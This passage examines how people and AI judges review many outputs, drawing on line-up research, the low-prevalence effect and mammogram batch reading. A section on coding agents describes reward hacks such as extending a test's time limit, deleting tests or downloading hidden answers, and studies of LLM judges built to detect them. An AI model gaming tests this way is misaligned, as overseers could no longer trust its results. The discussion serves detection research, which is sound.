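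In the second, harder task, the students saw 25 responses from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4 to the same prompt, and had ten minutes to list as many differences between the two models as they could. They listed more differences with the new interface and strongly preferred it. They also worked longer with it, 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8, and students who spent more time listed more differences. The interface may therefore have helped partly by keeping people interested in a tiring task.

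The researchers counted the differences that students wrote down but didn't check them against a list of true differences. A difference between two models also isn't necessarily an error in either. Students saw many responses in both conditions, so the experiment compared two ways of showing many outputs and didn't test whether showing many is better than showing one.

The eight case studies in the same paper come closer to error checking. In one, a user writing prompts for a journalism feedback tool looked at 50 responses to the same prompt and noticed that one had failed. Someone reading only three or four responses would probably miss a failure that rare. In another, a model repeated itself so often that the user could see where a response differed from the others by looking at the few stretches without highlighting.

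Readers also use highlighting to decide what to skip. One student said of sentences in a familiar colour, "I didn't read the sentence completely", because similar ones had come up before. That is a sensible way to read 50 responses in ten minutes. But a claims reviewer who reads five drafts this way will soon stop reading the repair bill. If the model has written the same wrong figure, £8,400, in all five, the matching colours will make it look as if it doesn't need checking.

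## Finding the one output that differs

Greying out repeated words or lining up drafts helps a reader find the output that differs from the rest. This helps the reader catch errors only if that output is also wrong. That is more likely if errors are the exception in the batch, which is the fourth premise of the argument for side-by-side review, but it isn't guaranteed.

### When a difference stands out

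In visual search experiments, psychologists measure how much longer people take to find one item as more items are added to the display. A red letter among green ones seems to stand out immediately, and adding more green letters hardly slows people down. A T among scattered Ls takes longer to find with each extra L, because no simple feature such as colour distinguishes it and people have to look around for it.

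A reviewer can see at a glance that one summary is half as long as the others, or has a blank where they have a policy number, but has to read the summaries to find a wrong date in the middle of a paragraph. If one of N summaries has an error like this and the reviewer stops on finding it, the search takes (N + 1)/2 readings on average. With ten summaries at two minutes each, that is 11 minutes, or 20 if none has an error and the reviewer reads them all.

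An insurer can sometimes spot the differing draft faster by changing the layout. If a program lists the dates from five drafts of one claim in a column, 8 March stands out when the other four dates are 3 March.

### An unusual output may be correct

A summary that differs from the others may still be correct. In a batch of nine burst-pipe claims and one fire claim, the fire claim has the most unusual summary, even if that summary is accurate. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 summaries, 100 of them wrong, and that half of the wrong summaries and 15% of the correct ones look unusual. A reviewer who flags every unusual summary will flag 50 wrong ones and 135 correct ones. Only 27% of the flags are right, and the reviewer misses the other 50 wrong summaries.

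Even a reviewer who knows that exactly one summary is wrong finds it harder to pick out of a larger batch. The reviewer chooses correctly only if the wrong summary gives more evidence of error than every one of the N − 1 correct ones. Under the signal-detection model, the probability of this is

P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, so φ(x − d′) describes how often the wrong summary gives evidence x, and Φ(x)^(N−1) is the chance that all the correct ones give less. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.13, like the teaching experts, the results are:

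| Summaries shown, exactly one wrong | Reviewer picks the wrong one | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 50% |
| 5 | 54% | 20% |
| 10 | 38% | 10% |

With nine correct summaries on the screen, there is a good chance that at least one looks suspicious by accident. The calculation assumes that d′ stays the same however many summaries the reviewer sees. Comparing summaries could still help if it raised d′. Psychologists have tested this most thoroughly with police line-ups.

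### The case for showing faces one at a time

In a photo line-up, a witness sees a suspect, who may be innocent or guilty, and usually five or more fillers, who are people the police know are innocent. A simultaneous line-up shows all the faces together. A sequential line-up shows them one at a time. The witness says yes or no to each face, and only the first yes counts. Police sometimes show the suspect's face alone instead, which is called a showup.

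Researchers test these procedures by showing people a film of a staged crime. Some participants then see a line-up that includes the culprit, and others see one with an innocent suspect instead. Picking the culprit counts as a hit, and picking the innocent suspect counts as a false alarm. Picking a filler counts as neither, because it puts nobody at risk of prosecution.

Wixted and Mickes, in *A Signal-Detection-Based Diagnostic-Feature Model of Eyewitness Identification*, recount how sequential line-ups, which show witnesses one face at a time, became popular. In a 1985 experiment by Lindsay and Wells, 43% of witnesses picked the innocent suspect from a simultaneous line-up, but only 17% from a sequential one. Correct identifications of the culprit fell much less, from 58% to 50%. Wells had argued that people who see all the faces together tend to pick whoever looks most like the culprit,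 even if the culprit isn't there. The sequential line-up was supposed to make witnesses compare each face with their memory instead.

In 2011, Steblay, Dysart and Wells reviewed 72 tests of the two procedures. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted, in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory*, quote the averages from the published studies of adults that used a full experimental design:

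| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses who picked the guilty suspect | 52% | 44% |
| Witnesses who picked the innocent suspect | 28% | 15% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.86 | 2.93 |

The higher ratio means that a suspect picked from a sequential line-up is more likely to be guilty. Such evidence persuaded police in Canada, the United Kingdom and about 30% of US jurisdictions to adopt some form of sequential line-up.

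### Better witnesses or more cautious ones

Mickes and colleagues object that the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate also rises when witnesses become more cautious. In an example from Wixted and Mickes, the witnesses' memory stays the same and only their threshold for picking someone changes. With a low threshold, 66% pick the guilty suspect and 34% the innocent one, a ratio of 1.9. With a high threshold, the rates fall to 25% and 2%, a ratio of 12.5. The claims reviewer shifted in the opposite direction, growing more suspicious, and the ratio fell from 4.4 to 1.7 while d′ stayed at 1.13.

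The formula for d′ doesn't settle the matter either. It gives 0.63 for simultaneous line-ups and 0.89 for sequential ones when applied to the averages in the table, but it is meant for yes-or-no judgments about a single item. A witness can remember the culprit fairly well and still pick a filler who looks more familiar. In a sequential line-up, a witness who picks a filler before seeing the culprit also can't go on to pick the culprit.

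A fairer test compares hit rates at the same false-alarm rate. Researchers ask witnesses how confident they are, then count only the identifications above a confidence cutoff. Each cutoff gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and plotting one against the other for all the cutoffs produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The procedure with the higher curve gives more hits at the same false-alarm rate.

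Mickes and colleagues ran three such experiments with a film of a man stealing a laptop. In the first, with 598 students, simultaneous line-ups did clearly better. When the false-alarm rate was 4.9%, witnesses identified the thief in 55% of simultaneous line-ups and 33% of sequential ones. When the experiment was repeated online with 631 people, the advantage was much smaller and could have been due to chance. In the third, 556 people saw line-ups in which the innocent suspect was a digitally altered photo of the thief, and the two kinds of line-up did about equally well. None of the experiments favoured sequential line-ups, but only the first gave good evidence against them.

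If an insurer's reviewers raise fewer false alarms when they see one summary at a time, the insurer may be able to get equally few from side-by-side review by ignoring low-confidence flags.

### Why other faces might help

Wixted and Mickes proposed the diagnostic feature-detection hypothesis to explain the simultaneous advantage. Suppose a witness describes a robber as a young white man and also remembers, but doesn't mention, his oval face and small eyes. The police look for a suspect who fits the description and choose fillers who fit it too. Everyone in the line-up is therefore young and white, whether or not the suspect is guilty, so age and race can't help the witness decide, but face shape and eye size still can.

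A witness who sees only one face may not realise that age and race aren't enough to identify the culprit. The suspect matches the witness's memory on both, so he seems familiar even if he is innocent. When the witness sees six young white men together, he can easily tell that age and race don't distinguish them, and he can concentrate on the other features.

The hypothesis has a simple mathematical form. Each feature gives off a memory signal. If the feature matches the robber, the signal averages 1 with a variance of 1.56, and if it doesn't, the signal averages 0 with a variance of 1. The witness adds up the signals. To measure how well the total separates guilty suspects from innocent ones, Wixted and Mickes use da, a version of d′ that allows the two groups to have different spreads:

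da = (average for guilty − average for innocent) / √[(variance for guilty + variance for innocent) / 2]

| Features the witness uses | Innocent: average (variance) | Guilty: average (variance) | da |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face shape only | 0 (1) | 1 (1.56) | 0.88 |
| All four | 2 (5.12) | 4 (6.24) | 0.84 |
| Face shape and eye size | 0 (2) | 2 (3.12) | 1.25 |

Age and race raise both averages by the same amount, so the gap between guilty and innocent suspects stays at 2. But they also add noise, which makes the gap harder to see. In this example, a witness who uses all four features does slightly worse than one who relies on face shape alone.

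A claims reviewer could benefit in the same way. A reviewer who opens a single summary may distrust its stiff wording, but with ten on the screen, they can see that the model always writes like that and move on to checking the figures.

Witnesses may be able to learn what the faces share even when they see them one at a time. Wixted and Mickes cite an experiment by Gronlund and colleagues that always put the suspect second or fifth in a sequential line-up. Witnesses who saw the suspect second did about as well as those who saw his face alone, while those who saw him fifth did about as well as those who saw a simultaneous line-up, presumably because they had learned from the first four faces which features to ignore.

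A much larger experiment also supports the hypothesis. In *Testing encoding specificity and the diagnostic feature-detection theory of eyewitness identification*, Carlson, Hemby and colleagues (2021) tested 19,414 people, some of whom saw only the inner part of the culprit's face, as if he had worn a hood. When the test showed these witnesses whole faces, they saw hair and ears they had no memory of. As the theory predicts, the extra features did more harm when witnesses saw one face than when they saw a line-up, where they could notice that everybody's hair was similar.

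### Faces to compare but not to choose

Line-ups could also beat showups because of what researchers call filler siphoning. A witness who guesses at a showup can only accuse the suspect, while a witness who guesses at a six-person line-up will usually pick a filler. The fillers would then protect innocent suspects without improving the witness's judgement.

Colloff and Wixted (2019), in *Why are lineups better than showups?*, separated the two explanations by showing witnesses the suspect, marked with a red border, alongside five other faces. Witnesses could only answer yes or no about the suspect, so any improvement had to come from comparing the faces.

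In the first experiment, with 1,041 students, the extra faces made no difference overall. They helped with a film about graffiti but not with the other film, about a mugging. The researchers then found a problem with the mugging line-up. When people in another study had to choose someone from the same faces, 45% of those who chose picked the innocent suspect, compared with 17% expected by chance. He looked too much like the mugger. The features they shared set him apart from the other faces, so witnesses had no reason to ignore those features.

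The researchers replaced him and repeated the experiment with 1,003 new students. The extra faces now helped, but only among people who said yes, for whom da rose from 1.45 to 1.54. When yes and no answers were combined, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Colloff and Wixted had planned to analyse the yes answers, following earlier line-up research, but had not predicted that the no answers would differ. In a third experiment, with 1,642 students and randomly chosen fillers, witnesses also discriminated better with other faces in view than with the suspect alone.

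An insurer could copy this design by putting a border round one summary, showing a few others for reference and asking the reviewer to judge only the marked one. The second experiment suggests a modest benefit. If its values of da behaved like ordinary values of d′, a reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 10% would catch about 60% of errors instead of about 57%.

### Is the simultaneous advantage real?

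Showing faces together has a fairly well established advantage over showing a single face, but it may have no advantage over showing them in sequence. An ROC curve depends partly on the number of faces and on the rule that the first yes counts, so two procedures can produce different curves even when the witnesses' memories are equally good. To avoid this problem, another group of researchers built a separate signal-detection model for each kind of line-up. They applied the models to 22 of the older studies, a new experiment with 589 people and eight more recent studies, and found no significant difference in discriminability in any of the three analyses.

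Across all 36 comparisons, with 10,913 participants, simultaneous line-ups had an average advantage of 0.09 on a scale like d′, and the median was 0.03. Witnesses were more cautious with sequential line-ups in the older studies and the new experiment, but not in the recent studies. The researchers don't rule out a small simultaneous advantage. They also point out that comparing faces might help witnesses while having more faces to choose from hurts them, as in the calculation for ten summaries, so that the two effects cancel out.

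These results are consistent if people learn what faces have in common from any set of faces, whether they see them together or one at a time. The insurer's claims reviewers are not really like a witness at a showup, because someone who has read 200 summaries one at a time already knows that the model writes stiffly. Side-by-side review may therefore help new reviewers, or reviewers faced with a new model, more than it helps experienced ones.

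### How similar the other items should be

*Modeling Face Similarity in Police Lineups* (Shen, Colloff et al., 2022) analyses an experiment with about 10,000 people that varied the fillers, the people shown alongside the suspect in a line-up. All the fillers matched the basic description of the culprit, but some line-ups used fillers who otherwise looked like the suspect and others used fillers who didn't. Witnesses identified the guilty suspect most often when the fillers looked least like him, and false alarms hardly changed. This suggests that police departments are mistaken when they choose fillers who look as much like the suspect as possible, which they often do to be fair to him.

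Shen and colleagues conclude that witnesses viewing a lineup judge how far the most familiar face stands out from the others. If the culprit's face gives a memory signal of 2, he stands out by 1 when lookalike fillers average 1, and by 1.8 when less similar fillers average 0.2. Dissimilar fillers make an innocent suspect stand out little more, because neither he nor they are the person the witness remembers. The fillers still have to match the witness's description of the culprit, since a suspect who is the only one with a beard would stand out whether or not he was guilty.

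This seems to conflict with the finding that people list more differences between a hotel and a motel than between a magazine and a kitten. But the students given those word pairs had to find any difference, while a witness has to decide whether one face matches a memory. A reviewer of AI outputs does some of both. Differences would be easy to find among summaries of the same kind of claim in the same template. But near-identical drafts from the same model may make a wrong summary harder to spot, because they are likely to be wrong in similar ways. Nobody has tested this with AI outputs.

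### What a claims reviewer has that a witness lacks

A witness compares each face with a memory and can't go back to the crime to check, while the claims reviewer can open the file and see that the repair bill was £4,800. If the reviewer always does so, it matters much less whether the summary looked odd. Comparison is more useful to reviewers who have no source or no time to consult it, but they may also have nothing like the witness's memory to compare the outputs with.

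The police also know that the fillers are innocent, so a feature that all the faces share can't prove guilt, and a witness can safely ignore it. But an insurer rarely knows which of its summaries are correct, so a reviewer who ignores what they share may miss an error. The insurer could make the review more like a line-up by showing each new summary next to a few that someone has already checked against their files.

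Finally, a batch of summaries may contain any number of errors, unlike a line-up, which contains at most one culprit. Researchers studying AI judges have begun to test such batches.

### AI judges that read several transcripts

Developers train coding agents partly by rewarding them when their programs pass automatic tests. An agent may then learn reward hacking, scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. For instance, an agent asked to make a slow program faster may extend the test's time limit. Since people can't read every agent transcript, developers use LLM judges to look for reward hacking.

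In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested whether these judges do better when they see several transcripts at once. Their dataset, TRACE, has 517 transcripts between a user and a coding agent, averaging about 26 turns. In 268 of them the agent hacks the reward in one or more of 54 ways, and the other 249 are benign. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them for realism and for hacks, accepting about 81%.

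Six models, all current in January 2026, then judged the transcripts in groups of one, five or ten. The researchers also varied the share of benign transcripts in a group from 25% to 90%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had a detection score of 45% with single transcripts and 63% with groups. Claude Opus 4.5 improved most, by 34 percentage points with groups of ten. On single transcripts it had been extremely cautious, flagging only real hacks but missing most of them.

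The judges also had to describe each hack, and another model checked whether the description matched the right category. This score rose by about 35% from groups of one to groups of five, but rose little more at ten. It was also higher when more of the group was benign, which fits the idea that a hack is easiest to notice against normal behaviour. Human reviewers may respond differently, since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The score measures how well the judges described the hacks, so it doesn't show directly that they found more of them.

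The judges were good at naming mechanical hacks such as rewriting a test, with scores from 0.6 to 0.95, but scored only 0 to 0.4 when they had to understand what the user really wanted. They often excused an agent because the user had accepted its work or because the agent had admitted that its code was inefficient. Even when the same group contained better examples, they tended to treat a degenerate solution as poor engineering rather than a hack.

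### What the rise from 45% to 63% means

The paper's introduction describes the 63% as the share of hacks that GPT-5.2 detects, but the detection score is a macro-F1. For each class, hacked and benign, F1 is

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (2 × correct labels + wrongly included + missed)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the hacked and benign classes. On a set with 268 hacked and 249 benign transcripts, very different judges can get the same macro-F1. The last three rows of this table show hypothetical judges whose scores match the published ones.

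| Judge | Hacks flagged | Benign transcripts flagged | Macro-F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 33% | – |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Strict | 14% | 4% | 45% | 0.67 |
| Equally perceptive but less strict | 63% | 37% | 63% | 0.66 |
| More discerning | 40% | 8% | 63% | 1.15 |

The best score for single transcripts is below the 50% a coin flip would get. GPT-5.2 may still have been able to tell hacks from benign work, because a judge with a high threshold for flagging can do that and score below 50%. Such a judge could go from 45% to 63% just by lowering that threshold. Claude's extreme caution in flagging single transcripts makes this plausible.

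Agreement between the judges suggests that some of the improvement is real. The three best models gave the same verdict on 91% of transcripts, but only 3.5% of benign transcripts drew a unanimous false alarm. If each judge had been flagging 37% of benign transcripts, judges that agreed so often would have shared far more false alarms. The case in the last row of the table is therefore more likely than the one above it, provided the agreement figures come from judges that saw transcripts in groups.

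The instructions may explain part of the gain. The published prompt describes the judge as "analyzing multiple agent trajectories" and includes instructions to compare them and identify outliers. If judges with a single transcript received the same prompt, they had nothing to compare it with and might reasonably have reported no outlier. A fairer test would use a separate prompt for single transcripts and have the judge decide only whether the agent cheated.

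It is also unclear whether the outputs in each group came from the same task. The researchers modelled the groups on a training method in which an AI makes several attempts at one task. But they asked Claude to make every scenario distinctive, and the transcripts cover more than 37 fields of engineering, so most groups probably mixed unrelated tasks. If five agents were all doing different jobs, a judge can't detect that four fixed a bug and the fifth deleted the test. The group can only show the judge what honest work generally looks like, as summaries of different claims do for a claims reviewer.

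That kind of learning could be useful, but in TRACE it might also be a shortcut. Claude wrote the hacked transcripts from one set of instructions and the benign ones from another, which asked for thorough testing and honest reporting. A judge that sees ten transcripts together may more easily notice a difference in style between the two sets that it wouldn't find in real agents' work. The figures for naming hacks also need clarifying, because the paper gives GPT-5.2 61% on single transcripts in one place and puts all the models between 35% and 41% in another.

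TRACE is still the most direct evidence that AI judges may catch more when they see several outputs together. To confirm this, a developer could collect real attempts at the same task, give the judge equivalent prompts for single transcripts and for groups, and report hits and false alarms separately.

### What no transcript shows

Comparing transcripts can reveal only what the transcripts record. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that had to work out which records in a telecoms database belonged to the same customer. One built a program to match the records. The other found the hidden answers online and converted them into the required format. Both received full marks. A reviewer who compared the two finished files could not tell which agent had cheated, because the files did not record how they were made.

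In that case, a log of the agent's actions shows the cheating. The agent's transcript may not include other facts, such as which files the agent could reach, what the scoring program received and where the final score came from. The computer that runs the test has this information, so Zheng and colleagues built a system that records it during each run and checks whether the agent influenced its score by a forbidden route.

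The evaluation used 456 transcripts, drawn from more than 31,000 public agent runs, that people had checked for reward hacking. The system was 96% accurate at telling whether an agent had used a loophole or had merely had one available, compared with 36% for a detector that saw only transcripts. The detector's accuracy is so low that it may reflect a poor detector as much as missing information. People had found reward hacking in 69% of the 456 transcripts, so if the test used a similar mix, calling every run a hack would have been more accurate than the detector.

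If most agents in the telecoms example had downloaded the answers, the honest agent's file would have stood out because it had a few wrongly matched records.

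## Reading a batch in sequence

A reviewer can learn from a batch without seeing two outputs together, as witnesses seem to do at a sequential line-up. An insurer can therefore group its summaries into batches and still show them one at a time. But reading one summary can distort the reviewer's judgement of the next, and after a long run of correct summaries the reviewer may look less carefully for wrong ones.

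### How one summary affects the next

Suppose the claims reviewer reads a badly garbled summary and then one with a single clumsy sentence. The second may look better than it would have on its own, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Or the reviewer may still feel suspicious and mark it down too, which is called assimilation. When translators scored several translations on one screen, their scores showed possible signs of both effects. A translation scored slightly lower beside a stronger one, but scores on the same screen were also closer together.

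People also expect runs to end. After approving nine summaries in a row, a reviewer may feel that an error is due and find fault with the tenth, much as a gambler bets on red after a run of black. If errors are independent, the tenth summary has a 10% chance of being wrong whatever came before it. (If the model fails on a whole type of claim, errors do come in runs, and a reviewer who has just found one has good reason to distrust the next.)

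In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a run of correct or wrong outputs at the start of a batch affects how people review the rest. They asked 2,784 people to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. The first three were all correct for some participants and all wrong for the others. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of them wrong, in random order.

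The first three figures made no meaningful difference to how people judged the other seven. Participants who had started with three errors rejected slightly more correct figures, but that may be due to chance. By contrast, Beck and colleagues cite an earlier study by Nourani and others in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more mistakes.

The experiment is good evidence against a strong and lasting first impression in a short batch, but it doesn't rule out weaker or briefer effects. Nobody told the participants whether their first three answers were right, so those who overlooked the errors had no reason to distrust the AI. Participants often overlooked errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions, catching only 31% of these compared with 82% of those that resembled a typing mistake. The averages over seven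 figures could also hide an effect that lasted for only one or two.

Other factors in the experiment had larger effects. Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer correct ones, which suggests that the extra work made them less willing to flag figures. An insurer that makes reviewers write a correction for every flag may get the same result. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Their overall accuracy was higher, but more than half of the seven figures were wrong, and scepticism improves accuracy less when 90% of the outputs are right.

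### When errors are rare

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in simulated baggage images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and plain letters.

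Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to an urban hospital's normal work, spread over nine months to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test session, where cancer was common, and missed a much smaller share of the cancers than the hospital's readers had. A test session differs from clinical work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

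Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each was between a search with rare targets (in 1 to 30% of trials) and one with targets in about half the trials. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in units of the spread among participants. When targets were rare, the criterion was 1.80 higher (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Discriminability was only 0.13 lower, and the interval included zero.

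People can therefore still tell targets from other things about as well, but they become much more reluctant to report a target. The true shift may be smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. The researchers also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

### Reluctance or skimming

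A higher criterion may mean that people read everything and demanded more evidence, or that they gave up sooner. Suppose the claims reviewer starts to skip a quarter of each summary. The hit rate falls from 44% to 33%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 7.5% because the reviewer can't wrongly flag a sentence without reading it. By the usual formulas, d′ drops only from 1.13 to 1.00, while c rises from 0.72 to 0.94. Skimming therefore looks much like caution in the hit and false-alarm rates, and the meta-analysis can't show how many of the misses come from each.

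Eye tracking can better separate the causes of misses. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that most misses of rare targets come from an incomplete search, and that in over a third of missed cancers the radiologist never looked at the area around the tumour. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the explanation for moving displays. Habit also contributes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes searchers who have pressed the "absent" button so often that they press it too soon. The mix of causes seems to depend on the task, and nobody has measured it for people who check AI-written text.

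Telling people what they have skipped doesn't seem to help. When researchers used eye trackers to show searchers which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, the searchers didn't search more thoroughly or miss fewer rare targets.

Feedback on each answer can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift toward reluctance was about one unit of g larger in studies where people learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Without feedback, people sometimes drift the other way. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people sorted items one at a time into two categories. As one category became rarer, they began to include in it borderline items they would previously have left out. In studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback prevented the shift toward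 reluctance but produced no reliable shift in the opposite direction.

A claims reviewer rarely finds out whether an approved summary was wrong, so the laboratory studies with constant feedback probably overstate the effect for this job. As the language model improves, the reviewer might even start flagging clumsy sentences as errors because so few real errors remain.

Suppose a better model gets only 1% of the summaries wrong. The last row of the table shows the results if the reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag errors, so that the hit rate falls to 30% while d′ stays at 1.13.

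| 1,000 summaries | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct summaries flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong | 44 | 56 | 90 | 33% |
| 1% wrong, same threshold | 4.4 | 5.6 | 99 | 4% |
| 1% wrong, more reluctant | 3 | 7 | 49 | 6% |

The better model prevents far more missed errors than the reviewer's reluctance causes. But the insurer now pays for 1,000 readings to catch three or four mistakes, and about 95% or more of the flags are false alarms. Some reluctance to flag is reasonable then, unless a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

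The laboratory evidence also applies better to this insurer than to the one with 100 wrong summaries, because most of the studies used targets in 2 to 5% of trials and few used them in more than 10%.

### Batches of mammograms

Breast screening offers the best evidence on what happens when experts read a batch in order. Radiologists look at one woman's mammograms at a time, but they may read dozens of cases in a row or fit them in between other tasks. If something looks suspicious, they recall the woman for further tests, though most recalled women do not have cancer.

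Three comparisons suggest that reading in batches reduces recalls. One comes from a busy practice that introduced uninterrupted batch reading in the early 2000s. The other two, one with tomosynthesis (a kind of three-dimensional mammography) and one without, come from *Batch Reading and Interrupted Interpretation of Digital Screening Mammograms* (2021).

| | Women recalled, interrupted | Women recalled, batch | Cancers found per 1,000, interrupted | Cancers found per 1,000, batch |
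|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice before and after the change | 20.1% | 16.2% | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Digital mammograms | 11.3% | 10.0% | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Digital mammograms with tomosynthesis | 8.3% | 7.0% | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The falls in recall are too large to be due to chance, and none of the differences in cancers found is statistically significant. But the mammograms were not randomly assigned to the two ways of reading. At the busy practice, batch reading also ended phone calls and other interruptions, so the lack of interruptions may have helped more than the batching itself. The batches there contained only about eleven cancers, too few to tell whether detection had changed.

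### Reversing the order for a million women

A tired reader might miss more towards the end of a batch. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time a vigilance decrement, and first saw it in radar operators during the Second World War. In England, two people read every woman's mammograms, usually in the same order. If both tire at the same rate, the women at the end of the batch get two tired readers. Reversing the order for one of them would give those women at least one fresh reader.

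Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, which covered 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres. The software randomly assigned each of 37,688 batches to be read by its two readers in the same order or in opposite orders. The median batch had 35 women.

| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
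| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Women about whom the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference in detection runs from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, so reversing the order is unlikely to find more than four extra cancers per 10,000 women. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of five, so this null result is much more informative than one from a small study.

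A woman's position in the batch did make a difference to individual readers in the trial. They recalled 6.4% of the women they saw first for further tests and 4.6% of those they saw fortieth, though their rate of detecting cancer stayed about the same. The trial doesn't show whether batches are better than interrupted reading, because everybody in it read batches.

If readers are more suspicious early on, we might expect reversing the order to change how often they disagree. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers have different weaknesses and raise false alarms about different women, so two suspicious readers won't necessarily flag the same ones. The second reader could also see the first reader's decision at 30 of the 46 centres, but the results were no different at the 16 where they couldn't.

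### Two hundred mammograms in a row

Many readers go straight from one batch to the next. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's data to follow them through up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Recalls fell whichever end of the batch the reader started from, so the women at the end weren't simply easier to judge. Recalls rose again after a break, and rose more after a night's rest than after a short pause.

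The researchers found no significant fall in detection, but their estimate does not rule one out. They report that the odds of detecting a cancer change by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra women. Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from about a 21% fall to a 3% rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a small fall in detection. Over the first 100 cases, radiologists detected 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women but raised ten fewer false alarms per 1,000, or about fifty fewer false alarms for each additional cancer missed.

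Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers become more reluctant to recall women as they read through a batch. English readers initially recall women with very slight signs of cancer, so they can raise their threshold a little and miss few cancers. Alternatively, readers may adjust to the images. In a study of 121,652 tomosynthesis examinations read by 15 radiologists, false positives and reading times also changed during a batch. AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost* quotes the researchers' view that this is consistent with perceptual adaptation, in which the eye gets used to what successive images have in common.

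The insurer's best response depends on which explanation is right. If reviewers only become more reluctant to flag errors, the insurer could get the same result by telling them to be less strict at the start. If they learn what normal summaries look like, it could begin each session with a few already-checked summaries, so that the early false alarms fall on those. Either way, the mammogram results are more encouraging about false alarms than about missed errors. They also come from specialists who read at least 5,000 cases a year and work at their own pace, which may not be true of the claims department's reviewers.

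### After the first error

A reviewer who has found one error in a summary may be less likely to find the next. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, and psychologists call the missed targets subsequent search misses. To measure them, researchers compare how often people find a target that appears alone with how often they find it after finding another. However, *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* reports two experiments in which finding one target did not make people worse at finding a second.

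Overlooking a second error after finding the first matters more when the reviewer corrects summaries than when the reviewer only accepts them or sends them back. A wrong date of loss is enough to send a summary back, so it matters little if the reviewer then overlooks a missing exclusion. But if the reviewer corrects the date and approves the summary, the missing exclusion goes through with a human's approval. In side-by-side review, a reviewer who finds a mistake in one draft may also check the others less carefully.

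Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, looked for something similar in AI systems that review scientific papers. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle error might be a number in the abstract that differed from the main text in the second decimal place, while a blatant one might be percentages that added up to more than 100. Each altered copy of a paper contained about four errors of different types and randomly varied severity.

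The researchers suspected that a blatant error might draw attention away from other errors in the same copy. The AI reviewers detected 50% of errors when the worst neighbouring error was clear and 45% when it was blatant, a difference of −4.9 percentage points before rounding (95% interval −11.8 to +1.2). The interval includes zero, so the difference could be chance, but it also includes a loss large enough to matter. When all the neighbouring errors were subtle, the reviewers detected 47%, though few errors fell into that group.

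Even a precise estimate would not have settled whether AI reviewers show satisfaction of search. Every altered copy contained several errors, so the experiment compared errors that appeared alongside worse ones with errors that appeared alongside milder ones, and never tested an error on its own. The researchers also grouped the results by which errors were in the copy, whether or not the AI had found them. A direct test would put each error in its own copy, which means twelve altered copies per paper instead of three. The researchers judged this too expensive, since testing just five papers this way would have cost about as much as the whole astrophysics part of the study.

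### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, an insurer could make them less rare by planting some. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, a system required in many countries that adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Airports use the system to train and monitor screeners, but Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, point out that it might also help screeners find real weapons.

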